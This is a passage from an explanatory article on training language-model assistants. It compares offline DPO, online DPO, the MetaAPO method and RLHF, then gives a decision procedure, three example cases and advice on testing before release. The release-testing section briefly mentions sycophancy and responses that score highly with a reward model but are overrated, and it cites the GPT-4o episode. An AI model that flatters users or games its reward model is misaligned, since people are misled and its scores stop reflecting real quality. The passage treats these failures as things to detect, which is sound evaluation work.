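Yang and colleagues economise on sampling instead. Their method, MetaAPO, generates fresh responses mainly where the stored data fall short. A small network takes the current policy's DPO score for a stored pair, which is low when the policy ranks the pair badly, and outputs a weight w between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − w, the policy writes eight new responses to that prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst. The loss for that prompt is then

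w · (DPO loss on the stored pair) + (1 − w) · (DPO loss on the fresh pair)

If w is 0.8, the policy generates new responses one time in five, and when it does, the stored pair gets four times the weight of the fresh one. Every eight steps, the network updates on recent pairs and lowers w where fresh pairs score better than stored ones.

MetaAPO sampled responses for 58% of the prompts and finished in 186 minutes, less than half the time online DPO took. Its unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 47.5%, compared with 43.8% for online DPO and 18.2% for offline DPO. The choice of prompts mattered, because the win rate fell to 42.6% when the researchers picked half of them at random.

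At October's prices, the time saved is worth only $76. If people judged the fresh responses, with one $1.30 comparison per prompt, skipping 42% of 64,000 prompts would save about $35,000. However, Yang and colleagues trained only on reward-model scores, so they didn't test whether the method works as well with human judgements.

### A decision procedure

A team can choose between the routes by working through five questions.

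1. Is the aim a new ability or a change of style? Fresh responses can only reinforce what the model already does occasionally. If it solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 16 responses has a 0.16% chance of containing a solution. Dong and colleagues believe their model's abilities came from pretraining and SFT. Their results fit this, since the fresh responses added almost nine points to the chat score but less than one on school mathematics. For a new ability, a team should start with SFT on good demonstrations, then use automatically checked rewards once the model sometimes succeeds.

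2. Does the store contain better responses than the current model's? People should compare the best stored response with the best of 16 new ones on a few hundred prompts. If the stored responses often win, filtering them is a cheap first step. If they rarely win, better labels won't help much, and the team needs fresh responses.

3. Is the scorer reliable on fresh responses? If it agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, fresh responses are usually worth their small cost, as the DeepMind comparison suggests. If it doesn't, stored pairs are safer, as Afzali and colleagues found with their small judge.

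4. Can the team get new human judgements? If so, it should spend them on the current policy's responses, especially where the scorer is unsure, and then retrain the scorer. If not, it should use a strong KL penalty and a short training run, because nobody will correct the scorer as the policy changes.

5. Are live trials safe? Where mistakes are cheap and easy to undo, users' reactions provide feedback on the newest model. Elsewhere, staff or paid testers have to take the users' place. A ban on live trials doesn't rule out fresh responses, because a team can generate and score them without showing them to any user.

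### Three cases

A software company with thousands of support transcripts and no annotators should start with relabelling. Its agents know the product better than a general model does, so many of their replies are probably worth imitating. The company can score each conversation by whether the customer returned with the same problem, add the verdict of an AI judge that also reads the customer's next message, and train on the best conversations. Most transcripts contain only one reply at each point, so filtering suits them better than building preference pairs.

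Human text isn't necessarily good training data. One dataset that Banerjee and colleagues tested inferred people's preferences from Reddit scores, and training on it made all three models worse. Filtering by topic and score didn't solve the problem. The researchers suggest that the scores partly reflected humour and visibility, and that forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers. Support transcripts can have similar faults. A curt reply may follow a long phone call, and a customer may be happy only because of a refund.

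Support staff should therefore compare about 300 of the new model's replies with the old model's, which would take about 35 hours at 419 seconds per comparison. If the new model does well, staff can correct its draft replies before sending them, which provides human feedback on fresh responses as part of their normal work.

A laboratory training a general assistant, by contrast, should rely mainly on RLHF with fresh responses, because few stored responses are better than those of its newest model and it can pay annotators. It should keep collecting new comparisons as the policy improves, and can save money by sending annotators only the pairs on which its reward model is uncertain. It can also test on a small share of users, but after the GPT-4o episode it should give their votes limited weight. The laboratory's smaller models, however, should start by imitating the best responses from its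 largest model, which are probably better than any they can write.

A crisis-counselling service can't experiment on its users, but it can start with past conversations it has permission to use and have senior counsellors choose the ones worth imitating. If they have time, the same counsellors can also compare new responses in private. Even 10,000 such comparisons would cost less than the expected loss from one live trial, where a failure could cost $5 million. Simulated users can help find failures, but they are too agreeable to show that a model is safe. After testing, the model should begin by drafting replies for counsellors to approve. A service with no experts to check the model's responses shouldn't release it.

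### Tests before release

Whichever route a team takes, people should compare the new model with the current one in a blind test, on prompts that were in neither model's training data. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a 55% win rate is only just distinguishable from chance. Benchmarks can't replace this test. Dong and colleagues could have raised their model's AlpacaEval score from 31.3 to 44.8, but its results on academic tests would have dropped significantly. They used human evaluation on randomly chosen prompts to choose which version to present.

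The team should also retest the model's older skills. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, online DPO raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 10.0% to 43.8%, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 71.0 to 63.4. Offline DPO left that score almost unchanged, at 70.2.

Some faults are easy to detect automatically. For example, a program can count the responses that stop mid-sentence at every checkpoint. When Banerjee and colleagues increased their spending on machine-made data to $1,000, the share of one model's responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%, and its helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%. A sharp rise in the count is a reason to run a full evaluation, but the model may have other faults even if the count stays steady.

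Release tests for both routes should include the earlier check for sycophancy. After RLHF, they should also include the check for high-scoring responses that are overrated. After relabelling, testers should hold whole conversations with the model and check whether it repeats names or personal details from the transcripts.

Detecting rare failures takes much larger tests. If testers find no serious failure in n conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So even if 1,000 test conversations contain no serious failures, a service that handles 10,000 conversations a day could still have about 30 a day. The operator should therefore release the model to a small share of users first, have people monitor the conversations, and keep the previous version ready to restore.
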